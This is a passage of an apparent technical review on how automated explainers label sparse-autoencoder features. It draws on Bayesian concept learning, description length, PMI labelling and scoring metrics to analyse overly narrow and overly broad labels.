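A second experiment used toys with 36 children aged three and four. *Learning Words in Space and Time* (Spencer, Perone and colleagues, 2011) reports that the children applied the new word to 40 percent of the other dogs, or their equivalents, after one example and 6 percent after three. Its table gives the adult figure after three examples as 9 percent, but Xu and Tenenbaum's own text gives 16, so the children's figures may not be exact, though the drop is large either way.

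### Does the effect depend on seeing the examples together?

Spencer and colleagues proposed instead that people who see three similar objects side by side compare them and notice small shared details, such as a dark green patch near the stem of a pepper. They may then look for the same detail in the test photographs without reasoning about probabilities. If so, the effect should disappear when people see the examples one at a time.

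The first experiment repeated the adult experiment with the examples shown together. The 19 participants chose 48 percent of the middle-level matches (other dogs, say) after one example and 11 percent after three. In the second, 20 people saw the three examples one after another, each for a second at a time. The effect reversed: people chose 31 percent of the matches after one example and 53 percent after three. In the third, 19 people saw six examples in sequence. They chose 40 percent of the matches after one example and 52 percent after six, but the difference was not statistically significant. The size principle predicts that six examples will narrow the choice even more than three.

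Later experiments point to another cause. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) gave different conditions to different people so that one trial could not influence the next. They found the narrowing whether people saw the three examples together or in sequence, and whether the examples were distinct or identical.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, then ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each, varying the details that differed between the two original studies. The order of the trials mattered most. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw the single examples first, while people in Spencer and colleagues' sequential experiments started with the sets of three or six. The table gives the size of the narrowing effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of their standard deviation. A negative value means people generalized more widely after three examples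 than after one.

| How people saw the three examples | Single examples first | Sets of three first |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| One after another | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

When the trials with a single example came first, the effect was large whether people saw the examples together or one after another. When the trials with three examples came first, it vanished or reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has already seen three green peppers treats the single pepper in a later trial as a fourth example and so generalizes narrowly from it too, which would remove the contrast between the two kinds of trial. This account doesn't fully explain why the effect reversed when the examples came one after another, and they call their explanation for the reversal highly speculative.

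In two supplementary experiments, Spencer and colleagues had also tried the reversed order with examples shown together, and concluded that it did no harm. Their figures fit Lewis and Frank's account better. People chose 25 percent of the matches after one example and 17 percent after three in one experiment, and 16 and 11 percent in the other. Those gaps are much smaller than the 38-point gap in their main experiment with examples shown together.

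Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Learning Words in Space and Time: Contrasting Models of the Suspicious Coincidence Effect* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulation of attention and memory in which objects close together in space and time interact. The simulation fitted Spencer and colleagues' data better than a Bayesian model did, even though the Bayesian model could switch between two sampling assumptions. But in those data the sequential trials also came in the reversed order, so a good fit cannot show that timing caused the reversal. The narrowing itself has held up well, but it remains uncertain whether people get there by anything like the Bayesian calculation.

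### How far people trust the examples

Strong and weak sampling are extremes, and real examples usually fall somewhere between them. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone learning how strong beer is by trying four beers, all between 4.5 and 4.6 percent alcohol. Four independent random draws from all the beers in the world would be good evidence that beer is always about that strong, but two of these four are the same brand, and all are Australian beers that tend to be sold in the same places. A sensible drinker would count them as perhaps one or two independent examples and would not be surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5 percent.

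They express this with a number θ between 0 and 1, the probability that any given example is a strong sample:

P(x|h) = (1 − θ)/|𝒳| + θ/|h| if x is in h, and 0 otherwise,

where |𝒳| is the number of all possible items. Setting θ to 1 gives strong sampling, and setting it to 0 gives weak sampling, because the likelihood is then the same for every consistent hypothesis.

Suppose there are 100 possible items, and a narrow hypothesis covers 10 of them while a broad one covers 50. With θ = 1, each example favours the narrow hypothesis by 5 to 1. With θ = 1/3, each example has a likelihood of 0.04 under the narrow hypothesis and 0.0133 under the broad one, a ratio of 3 to 1. After four examples, the combined ratios are 625 to 1 and 81 to 1. The more cautious learner, with θ = 1/3, reaches the same conclusion but needs more examples to become equally sure.

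The same caution applies to activating passages, because text collections contain a lot of repetition. Twenty passages copied from one standard contract are closer to a single example than to twenty. Some labelling pipelines remove exact duplicates, but this only partly helps, because two contracts written from the same template can differ in every name and date.

To find out what people assume, Navarro and colleagues gave 22 students three problems: the temperatures at which a bacterium survives, the soil acidity that produces a certain flower colour and the hours when a bandicoot looks for food. Each problem had three rounds, starting with a few known values and adding more in each later round. After each round, the students judged how likely 24 other values were to share the property, for a total of 216 judgments each.

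If people assume strong sampling, their estimates for values outside the known range should fall as they see more examples inside it. The estimates did fall, but by an average of only 2.3 percentage points per round, and they fell for 17 of the 22 students. When the researchers estimated θ for each student and problem, low values were the most common for the bacterium and the flower. For the bandicoot, the estimates formed two clusters, one low and one high.

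Although all the students saw the same examples, some narrowed their estimates sharply as examples accumulated and others hardly at all, so the average describes few of them. The average effect was also much weaker than the drop from 76 to 16 percent in the word experiment. One likely reason is that dogs and Dalmatians are familiar categories of very different sizes, while a range of temperatures has many similar alternatives. Another is that someone who labels three objects for a learner appears to be choosing them to be helpful.

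A single set of judgments isn't enough to tell what a person assumes about sampling, because someone who expected a small range from the start will generalize as narrowly as someone who trusts the examples to be random. Distinguishing them requires changing the number of examples, since a prior stays fixed while the size principle gets stronger with each example. Similarly, a language model could write a narrow explanation because of its prior expectations or because of the weight it gives to the examples. Comparing explanations written from 5, 10 and 40 passages would help to tell which.

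### Why someone chose the example

In another experiment in 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum had either a knowledgeable teacher or the learners themselves pick the additional objects that the new word applied to. According to Spencer and colleagues, people generalized more widely from examples they had chosen themselves. Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment and report that the narrowing appeared only when an informative teacher chose the examples.

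The Bayesian account predicts this difference because the absence of an item counts as evidence against it only if the item could have appeared. If "fep" meant "dog", a teacher who knew the word could have picked a poodle, so three Dalmatians from a teacher suggest that poodles are not feps. A learner who picks two more Dalmatians and finds that they are also feps has learned nothing about poodles, because the learner tested only Dalmatians.

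Navarro and colleagues use the same reasoning to suggest why their students treated the bacterium and flower problems differently from the bandicoot one. An experimenter decides which temperatures to test, so a missing temperature may be one that nobody tried, whereas a bandicoot chooses its own hours, so its absence at noon is stronger evidence that it is inactive then. They also considered a simpler explanation, that the problems differed in how many examples each round added. They conclude from their two experiments that the pattern of examples affects what people assume.

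A sampling frame is a rule about which items can appear as examples. If examples can come only from a set F, the likelihood of each is 1/|h ∩ F| instead of 1/|h|, because only the part of h inside F can supply examples. When two hypotheses have the same overlap with F, no number of examples will favour either.

In a collection of computer code, for example, "software licences" and "legal text" cover almost the same passages, so a hundred licences would be no more help than one in choosing between the two labels. But an explainer that treated the hundred as a random sample of legal text would become almost certain that "software licences" was the right label.

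Choosing the passages with the strongest activations imposes a frame too. The top twenty passages for the legal feature would be contracts whether or not it also responded to other text, so they give no reason to prefer "contracts" to "legal text". A reasoner who mistook them for random draws would prefer "contracts" by 5²⁰ to 1, or about 95 trillion to 1. This error comes from a false belief about how the passages were chosen, and reasoning better from that belief would increase the error.

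Telling the explainer how the passages were chosen might therefore help, since that information is a reason to doubt the narrow reading. But the explainer still couldn't recover the missing categories, because the fact that these passages are the strongest activations doesn't show whether the weaker ones are court rulings, political speeches or noise.

A negative example is an item that someone has explicitly labelled as outside the concept. A poodle labelled "not a fep" eliminates both "dog" and "animal", under either strong or weak sampling. Negative examples are more informative when they are close to the positive ones. A truck labelled "not a fep" eliminates only hypotheses so broad that few people would have considered them. Xu and Tenenbaum note that negative examples are often helpful but not necessary, and that children usually learn without them.

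### People and language models in the number game

The work above describes an ideal learner and human participants, but the explainers that label features are language models. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared the two on the number game. It used existing human answers for 255 sets of one to four example numbers. For each set, at least nine people had judged whether numbers from 1 to 100 belonged to the same concept. The researchers asked o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the same questions ten times each, with little instruction beyond asking for a yes or no.

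People and the model differed most clearly when given a single example. People who saw one number extended the concept to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared a property with it, such as other multiples of five. The model mostly accepted only the example itself. With two or three examples, it began to find rules, and with four, its answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's predictions as people's were. It also relied more on mathematical rules and less on closeness than people did.

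To find out why, the researchers compared both sets of answers with several versions of the Bayesian model. The table gives the average divergence between predicted and actual answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, equal weight on rules and ranges | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, weight fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
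| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most probable hypothesis only, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Highest likelihood only, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version fits people worst and o1-mini best. It always picks the smallest hypothesis that contains the examples. Because the hypotheses include ranges only one number long, it does not generalize at all from a single example. On this evidence, o1-mini behaved like a learner that applies the size principle without a prior to counteract it, and such a learner is likely to overfit.

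In the human column, removing the size principle did not worsen the model's fit to people, as the divergence fell from 0.36 to 0.33. In Tenenbaum's original study, the same change clearly worsened the fit. The averages in the newer comparison include sets with only one number, where the principle has the least effect, which may hide its effect on larger sets. The result still weakens the case that people follow the principle in general. Averaging over hypotheses seems essential in both studies.

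These results don't establish that explainers generalize too little. The pattern varies between models: Bazigaran and Sohn found weaker and less systematic generalization in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B than in o1-mini, and all four are well behind the models of late 2026. Explainers also usually see ten or more passages, well more than o1-mini needed to match people. And they write their descriptions in words, which makes naming a familiar category much easier than saying "only this example".

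The models that Liu and colleagues tested had nearly the opposite problem, because they made little use of the examples. The two results are compatible, since Liu and colleagues' prompts named the topic while the number game gave no hint of one. Feature labelling falls between the two, because the prompt doesn't name the topic but the passages suggest it.

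## Judging how specific an explanation should be

An explainer often has to choose between a narrow description and a broad one that fit the same passages. The size principle offers a way to calculate which to prefer. It treats each description as a hypothesis, whose size is the number of passages it would apply to, and counts every random example that fits both as evidence for the smaller one.

Used alone, that rule would always select a list of the passages the explainer saw, which is the extreme case of overfitting. The rule needs a penalty to offset this, and length is the natural thing to penalize, because a list of passages takes far more words than "legal text".

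### The cost of an explanation in bits

Weighing length against size requires a common unit. Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which n snippets of text activated a feature. The sender first transmits the explanation h, which takes L(h) bits. The receiver then knows that every snippet lies in the extension, so pointing to each one takes another log₂|h| bits, where |h| is the number of snippets in the extension. The total cost is

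C(h) = L(h) + n log₂|h|.

This is Bayes' rule in another form. Let the prior probability of an explanation be proportional to 2 to the power −L(h), so that it halves with each extra bit of description. Under strong sampling, the likelihood is (1/|h|)ⁿ. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives C(h), apart from a constant. The explanation with the lowest C(h) is therefore the most probable, and if its C(h) is k bits lower than another's, the odds in its favor are 2ᵏ to 1.

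A hypothetical collection contains about a million snippets, so identifying any one of them takes 20 bits. Three explanations fit the examples, and every snippet that matches one explanation also matches the next.

| Explanation | Bits to describe it | Snippets covered | Total bits, 3 examples | Total bits, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feeding a sourdough starter | 40 | 50 | 56.9 | 96.4 |
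| baking | 12 | 500 | 38.9 | 101.7 |
| food | 8 | 5,000 | 44.9 | 130.9 |
| bare list of the examples | 20 per example | 3 or 10 | 64.8 | 233.2 |

With three examples, "baking" scores 6 bits better than "food", which gives odds of about 60 to 1 in its favour. With ten examples, all about sourdough starters, the sourdough description scores 5.2 bits better than "baking", or about 37 to 1. Each example adds 3.3 bits to the score of the narrower of two neighbouring explanations, so the sourdough description, which is 28 bits longer than "baking", scores better from the ninth example on. The list never scores better, because each new example makes it at least 20 bits longer.

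The formula rules out any explanation that misses even one example, which is too strict for features with stray activations. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) relaxes this in its model of how people play the number game. It assumes that each example comes from the concept with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from anywhere in the range. If ε is 5 percent in the baking example, a snippet outside the extension takes 24.3 bits to encode. Suppose one of the ten examples is about pastry. The total is then 115.8 bits for the sourdough description and 102.4 for "baking", so a single exception is enough to make "baking" the preferred explanation.

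Ellis's model also comes closest to carrying out the whole calculation for descriptions in English. A language model proposes up to 100 concepts, such as "powers of two", and translates each into code that lists its members. Ellis's model then weights each concept by its prior times its size-principle likelihood. It matched the ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants fairly well with a prior from an ordinary language model, and very closely with a prior tuned to human ratings. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) describes a similar model that adjusts the strengths of the prior and the likelihood to fit people's answers. The formula above assumes that both strengths are one. Both models describe human learners, and neither has been used to test feature explanations.

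### When the examples are not random draws

Whether ten examples support the narrow description depends on how they were chosen. If the feature responds to all 500 baking snippets, the chance that ten random draws all come from the 50 about sourdough starters is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so the formula treats such a sample as strong evidence for the narrow description. But suppose the feature responds to all baking and most strongly to sourdough starters, and the explainer sees the ten strongest snippets. All ten will then be about sourdough starters, and the formula will still favor the narrow description by 5.2 bits, even though the broad one is correct.

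A corrected likelihood is the probability of the examples given both the explanation and the method of selection. The ten strongest snippets would be the same whatever else activates the feature, so every explanation that covers them has a likelihood of 1. The term n log₂|h| disappears, and only the description lengths remain: 40 bits for the sourdough description, 12 for "baking", 8 for "food" and 200 for the list. "Food" now scores best because it is the shortest, although nothing in the examples favours it over "baking". The correction removes a false argument for the narrow label but adds no evidence about how broad the feature is.

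Sampling from the whole activation range does provide evidence. Ten random draws from the 500 activating snippets would include about nine unrelated to sourdough starters. "Baking" would require 101.7 bits and "food" 130.9, so the correct label would be ahead by 29 bits. This assumes that the weak activations are not mostly noise.

Scoring must also account for how the snippets were sampled. Suppose a researcher tests the sourdough description on ten snippets from the strongest 50 and ten from the other 450. It covers all of the first group and none of the second, for an apparent recall of 0.5. Each snippet in the first group represents 5 activating snippets and each in the second represents 45, so weighting them accordingly gives the true recall, 0.1. This correction requires snippets from both groups, so some sampling across activation levels is necessary.

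Unlike a child learning a word, researchers can also count how often the feature activates. If it activates on 500 snippets, they know without reading any of them that an explanation covering 50 has a recall of at most 0.1, and that one covering 5,000 has a precision of at most 0.1. But a matching count is weak evidence that an explanation is right, since another explanation, such as "gardening", might also cover 500 snippets.

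The corrected likelihood, the weighting and the count are inferences from sampling theory, and none of the labelling studies described so far tested them on features. Only the simpler advice to sample across activation levels has direct support, from the comparison by Paulo and colleagues. They add that testing only on the most strongly activating passages would have hidden the weakness of labels written from such passages.

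### Rewarding informative descriptions

Labels can also be too generic, and one well-known method was built to prevent that. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022), human annotators described the images that activated one neuron as "text". That was accurate, but the neuron responded specifically to text on screens. The researchers' labelling method, MILAN, therefore looks for the description d that has the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the activating images E:

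pmi(d; E) = log p(d|E) − log p(d).

Here p(d|E) is the probability that a person shown those images would write d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d for an arbitrary neuron. Hernandez and colleagues estimated both from about 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons. "Text" is a likely caption for images of screens but also for many other neurons, so the second term lowers its score.

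By Bayes' rule, full PMI also equals log p(E|d) − log p(E). The last term doesn't depend on the description, so the description with the highest PMI also has the highest likelihood. Full PMI therefore cancels the prior and leaves only the size principle, under which the bare list scores highest, though Hernandez and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

In MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues subtract only a fraction λ = 0.2 of log p(d), because full PMI penalizes common words such as "the" and produced clumsy sentences. If −log₂p(d) is the description length L(h), the cost becomes (1 − λ)L(h) + n log₂|h|, which keeps 80 percent of the penalty on length. The table applies different rules to the three random examples from before, and the lowest number in each row marks the preferred explanation.

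| Rule | Sourdough starter | Baking | Food | Bare list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 40.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |
| Full bit cost (λ = 0) | 56.9 | 38.9 | 44.9 | 64.8 |
| MILAN's weight (λ = 0.2) | 48.9 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 52.8 |
| Full PMI (λ = 1) | 16.9 | 26.9 | 36.9 | 4.8 |

Rewarding only brevity selects the broadest label, while rewarding only informativeness selects the list. Between these extremes, "baking" scores highest until λ reaches about 0.54. This only approximates MILAN, because MILAN estimates the two probabilities with separate models and chooses among at most 50 likely captions, none of which would be a bare list.

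Hernandez and colleagues tested the method on four image networks by measuring how closely its descriptions matched human ones in meaning. Weighted PMI beat ordinary captioning on all four, by 0.01 to 0.08 on scores of around 0.3. This shows that a moderate reward for specificity helps. However, the people and the method both saw only the 15 images that activated each neuron most strongly. If those images were unrepresentative, both would have been misled in the same way and still agreed.

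The surprisal score in Paulo and colleagues' study resembles PMI with the roles reversed. It measures how much an explanation raises a language model's probability of a passage, compared with a fixed placeholder explanation, and checks whether the gain is larger for activating passages. Its rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.34, against 0.69 for fuzzing, so this version was a poor guide, although the idea is sound in principle.

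The generic labels that worried Hernandez and colleagues are still common. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed short labels that human experts had written for 722 SAE features from two models. The experts used only 235 different labels, averaging three words, and gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label narrows the 722 candidates to the equivalent of about seven. The experts' notes describe various "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, in scientific writing or mainly after prepositions, which shows that some of the labels were too broad.

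McCann proposes a discrimination score to detect labels that don't distinguish a feature from similar ones. For a feature f and a similar feature g, a judge model sees one text that activates only f and another that activates only g, and uses f's label to decide which text activates f. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. The test would take roughly 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection scoring, and McCann has not run it. Another proposal, which needs less compute, divides a label's detection score by the number of features with exactly the same label. This measures fit poorly, because rewording "plural nouns" as "nouns in the plural" for one feature would remove that label's penalty without making it more specific. Two features in different layers may also respond to the same text, and the penalty would then lower their scores even though they should have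 the same label.

### Rewarding short descriptions

Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one that minimizes the combined length of the explanation and a description of whatever it leaves unexplained. Labelling pipelines rarely measure either length. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for explanation length, though they believe shorter explanations are generally more useful.

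Longer explanations seem to be only slightly more accurate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment on 2,240 features from 28 SAEs, in which the explainer had a budget of 15, 30 or 60 words. Its explanations averaged 23, 29 and 35 words, and their accuracy on a strict ranking test rose from 57.3 to 58.9 to 60.2 percent.

A compact language can shorten explanations without making them less accurate. In *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the explainer writes in a small formal language instead of free English. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches any form of a word, and a "field" matches a category such as colours. The explainer can put these pieces in sequence, list them as alternatives or restrict them to a context. The explanation for a feature that activates on times followed by "p.m." is the field "time" followed by the symbol "p.m.".

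Boggust and colleagues compared this formal language with two standard prompts for English descriptions, on features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy was similar overall, but the median description was 41 characters long in the formal language, compared with 55 and 139 for the two English prompts. When the explainer saw different random samples of the same feature's examples, it produced identical descriptions 33.6 percent of the time in the formal language, compared with 12.2 percent and 0 percent for the English prompts. A description that changes less with the sample is less likely to reflect chance patterns in that sample, although repeated samples from a narrow pool could produce the same wrong description every time.

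In a further study, 24 AI experts read a description of a feature and wrote phrases they expected to activate it, along with a near miss they expected not to. They did at least as well with the formal descriptions as with the English ones for 9 of 12 features. One feature activated on forms of "expected to", but its English description was too narrow because it added that the phrase indicates anticipation about the future. A participant relied on that detail and wrote a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly.

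Favouring short explanations can cause the opposite mistake, a label that is too broad. One feature that activates on famous musicians' names, such as "Taylor Swift", was described as "musician", so a reader would wrongly expect it to activate on "guitarist" too. Choosing by length alone would favour "musician" over "names of famous musicians". The full bit count would include a penalty for the extra text that "musician" covers, provided the examples were a fair sample.

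Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, tested the minimum description length principle more directly, on SAEs themselves rather than on their labels. They trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, holding reconstruction error constant. The widest SAEs had features that looked like whole digits memorized from the data, and the narrowest had features that looked like small fragments. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest total description, and its features were pen strokes that many digits share.

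The paper also estimates how many bits it takes to describe GPT-2's internal state for one token. If L₀ of D features are active and each needs B bits for its strength, the description takes at most about L₀(B + log₂D) bits. A typical SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000 needs 1,405 bits. The equivalent of a bare list is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text, only one of which is active at a time. The paper reports 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but that figure comes from multiplying B by log₂D. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs but by a much smaller margin.

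These results support the idea that description length penalizes memorization, but they do not show that a short label is correct. A label can be short even when the computation behind the feature is complicated. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a related problem for methods that break down a model's weights. Researchers want short descriptions of the computation, but the lengths they minimize are only proxies for the length of such a description.

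### Explanations that are hard to vary

Philosophers of science have long argued that a good explanation should fit the evidence without being adjustable to fit anything. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects such criteria into an "explanatory virtues" framework for research on the inner workings of neural networks. One criterion, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that good explanations are hard to vary. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis is a harder explanation of winter to vary than the myth that winter comes when Persephone visits Hades, because changing the tilt would change the predictions, while other gods would serve just as well in the myth.

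Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation E as hard to vary if it is a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data given the explanation and k(E) is its complexity. If the size principle supplies the probability and description length supplies the complexity, hv is the bit cost with its sign reversed. The paper does not make this substitution, but it suggests a check on gerrymandered labels: remove or replace each part and see whether the fit gets worse. A part that makes no difference should go.

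Two more of their criteria describe overfitting closely. Accuracy is fit to the data available when someone wrote the explanation, and fruitfulness is fit to data that was not available then. An overfitted explanation has much more of the first than the second. (Their "precision" is a different quantity from the ratio of that name: it measures how sharply an explanation's predictions rule out possible data.)

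The framework also values unification, and methods score lower on its rubric if they give no credit for a single account over several separate ones. The bit cost has no such term. It treats the examples as independent draws, so an explanation gets no bonus for connecting them, and a gerrymandered label is penalized only for its extra length and any excess breadth. Whether that penalty is enough depends on how simplicity is measured. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures, which are the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently. For example, "bread, cakes and pies" names three things and "feeding a sourdough starter" arguably one, yet the second may take more bits. They call the right measure an open question. They also apply the framework to whole research methods, such as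 SAEs, so it has not yet been tried as a score for individual labels.

### Length depends on the language

A preference for short descriptions depends on a prior choice of language, as the word "grue" shows. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented it in the 1950s. It applies to things examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "Green" seems simpler only because English has a word for it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colors, would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise".

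This problem affects feature labels in practice. "Baking" takes 12 bits to encode because English speakers often talk about it, and a language model may have learned concepts for which English has no word. The choice of language also changes experimental results. When Ellis replaced English hypotheses with Python programs, the model's predictions of human ratings became significantly worse, even with the prior for programs tuned to human data. This supports using English to predict people's judgments, but it doesn't show that English matches the concepts inside a language model.

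With random examples, the choice of language matters less as the number of examples grows. Switching from one general-purpose language to another lengthens an explanation by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a manual for translating between them, while each example adds support for the explanation with the smaller extension. If the switch made "baking" 28 bits longer, "baking" would need ten examples to overtake "food". But the fixed number could be in the thousands. With the strongest examples, the corrected likelihood is the same for all the candidates, so the choice between them depends entirely on the language.

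Recall and precision don't have this weakness, since they depend only on what a description covers. But they can't distinguish two descriptions that agree on the whole test collection, as with green and grue emeralds. The same problem can arise with the feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello", the shorter label will pass every test even though it is wrong.

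### Extensions depend on the text collection

The number of snippets an explanation covers depends on the collection. In a collection taken from bread-making forums, the sourdough description might cover 50 snippets and "baking" only 60. Each example would then favour the narrower label by 0.26 bits, and "baking" would stay ahead until the 107th example instead of the ninth, as in the earlier collection. Neither answer is more correct in general. A researcher has to decide which text the label should apply to and count the snippets it covers there.

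Van der Ben and colleagues found that, for one model, the choice of text collection accounted for 50 percent of the variation in detection scores, while the choice among three SAEs accounted for 11 percent. This is indirect evidence of how much the collection matters, because they measured scores rather than extensions. Part of the variation may also reflect real differences in how features behave on different kinds of text.

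Even within one collection, the comparison depends on a good estimate of how many snippets each description covers. If the sourdough description really covers 100 snippets instead of 50, its bit total for ten random examples rises by 10 to 106.4, and "baking" then has the lower total. An error of that size is easy to make, since a random sample of 10,000 snippets from the million would contain about five on baking and probably none or one on sourdough starters. Asking a scorer to read the entire collection would not solve the problem, because if it wrongly accepted one snippet in a thousand, it would add about 1,000 false matches to the 50 real ones. The bit total is therefore more useful for understanding why an explainer goes wrong than for choosing between labels with similar totals.

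### Some features respond to odd sets

Even with a penalty on length, a longer explanation can score better when a feature really does respond to two unrelated things. Suppose a feature activates on baking and on tax law, each with 500 snippets and a 12-bit description, and that joining the descriptions with "or" takes 2 more bits. Ten random examples include five of each. Allowing for exceptions as before, "baking" alone takes 178.8 bits in total, because all five tax passages have to be treated as exceptions. "Baking or tax law" takes 126.4 bits, so it scores much better despite being longer.

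Under the formula, by contrast, a single stray passage should be left out of the label, because naming it adds 20 bits and saves only about 15. Each extra condition has to cover enough examples to save more bits than it adds, which is a more exact rule than a ban on lists.

In image networks, longer explanations can describe neurons more accurately, up to a point. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes neurons with logical formulas such as "water OR river". Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, with little improvement after that. Of 128 neurons the researchers inspected, 69 percent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated ones. For the second group, a list that includes unrelated concepts can be accurate. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations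 for Neurons* (2025) likewise expects that some behaviour will need longer explanations, even though these are harder for people to use.

A description can become too long to be useful. Boggust and colleagues found that their description language could easily express a feature for both clothing and the name "Ernest", but for more entangled features the explainer produced long lists of alternatives, such as "by", "last", "then" and an opening bracket. Measuring description length would at least distinguish these two cases.

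Some pipelines use a blunter rule. The judge in *SAEVerbalizer* scores explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity and specificity, giving a 1 to "an unrelated list, grab bag, or unusably broad label". It accepts comma-separated lists only if the terms describe one unified property. This rule suits its purpose of selecting clean features with a single meaning. Used as a general test, it would give the same low score to a label contrived to fit the examples and to an accurate description of a feature that responds to both baking and tax law.

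## Choosing a score that falls for both errors

Researchers need a score to measure how well an explanation matches a feature's activations, because rules about wording can't do this. Many popular scores drop when an explanation is too narrow or when it is too broad, but not in both cases. A score that doesn't penalize explanations for being too narrow will miss many overfitted ones. Choosing the highest-scoring explanations may produce vague ones if the score doesn't penalize those that are too broad.

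### Two bad explanations of one feature

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of the 100,000 text snippets in a corpus. A narrow explanation covers 250 of those 1,000 snippets and no others. A broad explanation covers all 1,000, along with 3,000 snippets on which the feature is inactive.

| Score | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.25 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.25 |
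| F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy | 99.25% | 97% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), so it stays close to the lower of the two. It ranks explanations in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU). The correlation in the table uses a yes-or-no value for both the explanation and the feature on each snippet.

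Unlike recall or precision alone, F1, IoU and correlation give both explanations scores far below 1. But each metric gives the two almost the same score, so a researcher who sees only an F1 of 0.40 needs the separate precision and recall figures to tell whether to widen the explanation or narrow it.

Accuracy, the share of snippets on which the explanation and the feature agree, is high for both. An explanation that covered nothing would be 99 percent accurate, higher than the broad one.

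The Matthews correlation is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. When a feature is rare, it is close to √(PR), where P is precision and R is recall, which makes thresholds easier to interpret. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used SAE features to help language models predict the outcomes of clinical trials. One language model named each feature, and a second used the name to predict which held-out passages activated it. Shen kept a name only if the Matthews correlation was at least 0.7. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 passed.

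On a corpus like the one above, a correlation of 0.7 means precision times recall is about 0.49. Both explanations in the table would fail, but a name that missed half the activating text could pass if it covered no other text. The equivalence is only rough for Shen's test, because test passages can contain a much larger share of activating text than a corpus does.

### Deleting and adding labels

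Oikarinen and colleagues based two tests for any score on their "pets" example. Each test starts with a neuron and an explanation that fits it well. For each of n inputs, aᵢ is the neuron's activation, and the concept label cᵢ is 1 if the explanation covers the input and 0 if it doesn't.

The missing-labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow by deleting about half the positive labels at random:

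c⁻ᵢ = cᵢ with probability 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

The extra-labels test imitates an explanation that is too broad. It keeps every positive label and adds about as many again at random:

c⁺ᵢ = 1 if cᵢ = 1; otherwise 1 with probability |c|/(n − |c|), where |c| is the number of positive labels.

A perfect explanation of the feature matches 1,000 snippets in the corpus. Deleting half its labels leaves about 500, so recall drops to 0.5 while precision stays at 1. Doubling the labels marks each of the 99,000 inactive snippets as a match with probability 1/99, which adds about 1,000 false matches and cuts precision to 0.5.

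In either test, the change in a score s is

Δs = s(a, c±) − s(a, c),

where c± stands for the altered labels. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a neuron counts as a success if its score falls by more than 0.001. Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real neurons in eight settings, including image classifiers and two GPT-2 models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passes if it falls for more than 90 percent of neurons in every version, averaged over the settings.

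The table gives the results for real neurons.

| Score | What it measures | Fell when half the labels were deleted | Fell when the labels were doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of covered inputs that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Inverse AUC | chance that a random covered input has a higher activation than a random uncovered one | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Mean activation difference | average activation on covered inputs minus the average on the rest | 59.8% | 99.3% |
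| Recall | share of activating inputs that the explanation covers | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC | chance that a random activating input has a higher concept label than a random inactive one, with ties counting half | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | correlation on a sample made up of top-activating and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy | share of inputs on which label and neuron agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |
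| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% |
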